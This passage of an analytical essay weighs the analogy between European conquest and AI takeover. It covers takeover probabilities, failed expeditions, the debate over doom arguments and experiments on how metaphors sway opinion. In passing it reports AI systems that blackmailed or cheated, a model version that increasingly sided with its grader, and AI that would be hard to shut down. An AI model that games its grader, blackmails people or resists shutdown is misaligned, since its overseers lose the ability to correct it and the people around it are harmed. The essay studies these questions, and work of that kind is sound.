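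The same difference can also lower one part of the risk while raising another. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI from elsewhere has a 50 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, and that 30 per cent of its attempts would succeed. People train another system themselves, which lowers the chance of an attempt to 20 per cent. But the training also teaches the system how people protect their computers and whom they trust, so 80 per cent of its attempts would succeed. The overall chance of a takeover is 15 per cent for the AI from elsewhere and 16 per cent for the system people trained, so people are no safer even though the second system is much less likely to try.

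European conquerors needed labour, which gave them a reason to keep conquered people alive. That need also led Spanish officials, from the 1570s, to conscript more than 13,000 Andean men a year for the silver mines of Potosí. An AI that took over might not need human labour, so the comparison may make readers too fearful of servitude and too hopeful about survival.

### Expeditions that failed

Narváez's disaster in Florida was far from the only European failure. Others include:

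- **The American south-east, 1539 to 1543.** Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, landed in Florida with more than 600 men to look for another rich empire. He died on the way, and about 300 survivors reached Mexico.
- **Yucatán, from 1527.** Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés, failed twice to hold the Maya lands there. Spaniards founded Mérida in 1542, but the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.
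- **Chile, from the 1550s.** The Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553. After 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío river, and most Mapuche there stayed independent until the 1880s.
- **China, 1521 and 1522.** Ming fleets defeated Portuguese ships near Canton. The Portuguese later settled in Macau, where they paid rent.
- **South-east Africa, 1570s.** A Portuguese expedition up the Zambezi lost many of its men to fever, including its commander, Francisco Barreto.
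- **Cambodia, 1590s.** A small band of Spanish and Portuguese adventurers killed one king and helped to install another. In 1599 their local enemies killed nearly all of them.
- **Japan, 1639 to 1641.** The shogun's government expelled the Portuguese and then confined Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour.

The careers of de Soto and Montejo count against Kokotajlo's suggestion that experience gave the conquistadors their advantage. Each had taken part in one of the great conquests, but neither could repeat that success. Kokotajlo could reply that neither later found a unified empire to seize.

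These failures show why three successes alone can't establish a success rate. Suppose there were 40 expeditions, and that such expeditions succeed either half the time or a tenth of the time. If someone picks three at random and all three succeeded, that result is 125 times as likely at the higher rate (0.5³ against 0.1³). But someone who searches all 40 for three successes will almost certainly find them at the higher rate, and will find them about 78 per cent of the time at the lower rate, so finding them favours the higher rate by only about 1.3 to 1. Kokotajlo's evidence lies between these extremes, because he went looking for a success but also gave reasons to think there were few comparable failures.

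A fuller list would still not give a reliable success rate, because the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. No European power tried to conquer Japan in this period. Spanish colonists in Manila sent Philip II a plan for conquering China in 1586, but he never acted on it. If conquerors avoid the hardest targets, their success rate will overstate how easy conquest is. That rate may still be the right one for an AI that could also choose its target and wait for a good moment.

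A low success rate would be less comforting if there were many attempts. With a 10 per cent chance each time, ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The Maya held out for 170 years, but the Spaniards kept coming back. But attempts by AI systems would not be independent if people learned from the first failures, and people would probably learn faster than the scattered peoples who could not warn one another.

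### Prophecies and strange ships

The choice of reference class can also determine whether fear of AI looks reasonable. In *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a man announces that God may arrive in 20 years or in 200. He says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't, they may all die. Briggs, a political scientist, argued that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have the same form. He gave such arguments "very close to zero weight" because every past claim of this kind had been wrong.

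One commenter answered with other warnings that would have sounded just as wild. In one, a physicist in 1942 says atomic weapons are coming. In another, a doctor in January 2020 wants to lock down a province because of a new disease. In a third, set in 1519, a scout reports that strangers have landed in giant boats, and some priests wonder whether a god has returned. The emperor dismisses the idea because the priests are always wrong, and the invaders soon destroy his civilization. The commenter thought there might be more stories of sudden European invasion than predictions of religious apocalypse.

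Briggs replied that he meant only claims that a god-like creature is coming and will bring either paradise or death. Linch Zhang, another participant, thought European conquest fitted even that description surprisingly well, since the newcomers arrived with overwhelming force against peoples with weaker weapons. Zhang found it much harder to think of cases where the right preparation had led to anything like heaven on earth, and suggested that the American expedition to Japan in the 1850s came closest. But he thought people could reasonably have believed beforehand that the foreigners' technology could do a lot of good and that negotiating with them was possible in principle.

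Zhang's reply shows that a society can lose everything to newcomers it has never heard of. It is weaker as an answer about prophecy, because it counts events rather than the predictions Briggs was counting. The scout in the example has already seen the ships, so he isn't making a prediction. The priests come from the Quetzalcoatl legend, which Townsend rejects. Judging how far to trust warnings requires cases in which somebody gave one beforehand, including the many in which nothing happened.

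Briggs's class of extinction predictions is also flawed, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one. Survivors would see only failed predictions, however dangerous the world was. Conquests partly avoid this problem because they ended one society's rule but left others to record what happened.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In an invented example, someone lists 100 failed prophecies of doom. By Laplace's rule, the next such prophecy has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. The same person lists 60 meetings with better-armed foreigners, 30 of which ended in conquest, which gives a 50 per cent chance. If the prophecies get a weight of 80 per cent and the meetings 20 per cent, the combined estimate is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the meetings. Those weights can't be derived from the lists and have to come from arguments about AI. The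 commenter who had brought up 1519 more or less agreed, and doubted that this "base-rate tennis" was very useful.

The commenter also gave a case where people did have time to prepare. Between 1807 and 1837, Māori groups fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids as they raced to acquire European muskets. Groups that got muskets early gained land and captives, but Māori as a whole lost heavily. Even when rivals are correctly warned of a threat, they may respond by arming against one another.

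### Stories that no evidence could refute

Matthew Barnett complained in 2024 that people mistake analogies for arguments. He took the complaint further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), written with Erdil and Besiroglu. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they acknowledge that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that its main chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, but "effectively zero empirical research". They ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, rather than proof that a hostile superintelligence exists, so that evidence could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say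 that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, they argue, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence.

This is a fair demand. A theory that friendly behaviour can't count against has to find its support somewhere else.

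One reply in a forum discussion of the essay was that arguments about future systems have to be partly logical, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until systems are very capable. When researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. This answers anyone who refuses to consider theoretical arguments, but Barnett and colleagues made a more modest demand. The experiment in which a version of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader comes closer to meeting it, because it could have had the opposite result. It tested whether training can produce aims that developers did not intend, but not whether such aims lead to disaster.

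The other reply matters more for the comparison with conquest. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases where AI systems blackmailed, cheated or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is "distinctly human", and rare. A participant replied that one superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because other people do not share all of that person's preferences. The conquests support this reply, since Cortés and Leopold had entirely human minds and that did not protect the people they ruled. The rarity of the behaviour doesn't settle much either, because the conquests happened even though most Spaniards took no part in them.

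Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. During that stage people could find and fix problems, as they have done with successive language models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons that will roast their owners once they are mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The East India Company is a real example of something that passed through such a middle stage, and it kept its power for decades after Parliament first regulated it. People may likewise have time to correct course with AI but not use it because they are making too much money.

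The European-contact analogy is open to the same criticism as the dragons when it is used as a parable, as in the dialogue about the strange ship. The criticism applies less to Kokotajlo's version, because readers can check his claims against the historical record, and he marked some of his own predictions wrong. But his inference from Mexico to AI remains as untested as any parable.

### Experiments on analogies

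All of these criticisms assume that analogies change what people think. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this with small samples in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. He then asked 42 political science students to advise on an invented international crisis. One version included details that recalled the Second World War, and with it the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars. The other recalled Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats. These details had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version were more willing to intervene.

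In the best-known later study, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read about rising crime in an invented city. Half read a version that described crime as a beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed more policing and punishment, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. In a second experiment, changing a single word produced a similar gap, 71 per cent compared with 54 per cent.

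When the metaphor opened the report, it affected which information readers wanted to look up next, but not when it came at the end. If the comparison to conquest works the same way, opening with Cortés will affect readers more than mentioning him at the end.

Other researchers could not reproduce the main result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, the largest with 1,026 participants, which added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". None found an effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement, whichever word the text used.

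The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that people had changed their minds about neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the policies on offer, and now saw them as social reform rather than enforcement. When they reclassified that policy, the data from the other team's largest experiment showed the expected effect. When they pooled those data with their own under the old classification, the effect reversed, so the result depended heavily on how they classified one answer.

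They also ran a cleaner experiment without the disputed policy, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read about a virus. That 7.6-point gap was much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment, whereas the 2011 paper had reported effects larger than the difference between the parties. A single metaphor probably influences some readers, but only slightly.

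The closest experiment on AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) (Sophie Hao, not the journalist Karen Hao). They analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these articles described the systems in human terms, using words such as "think", and half avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI is good for society.

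A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned directly of catastrophe. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the questions on testing were different before and after. The explicit warnings therefore had more effect than human-sounding language, but the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months could have effects that one session would miss.

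For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Over that period the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. These correlations can't show that the metaphors affected trust, because someone may choose the word "thief" because they already distrust AI companies.

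The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI. They include an alien, a frontier and humanity's own "mind children", but no conqueror or colonizer. Maas holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when an analogy is used to explain something, but too generous when a writer offers a conquest as evidence, because the causal claim about the conquest can be false. His examples from law show that the choice of analogy can have practical consequences. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared the systems to an art inspector who takes measurements, which would make it easier to argue that training them was lawful.

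None of these experiments tested the colonial comparison. A direct test could give one group a warning about AI that opens with Cortés and another group the same warning without him. Having a third group read about Japan, which stayed independent, could show whether a hopeful case moves opinion as much as a frightening one. If the effect were as small as in the cleaner crime experiment, researchers would need about 660 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.
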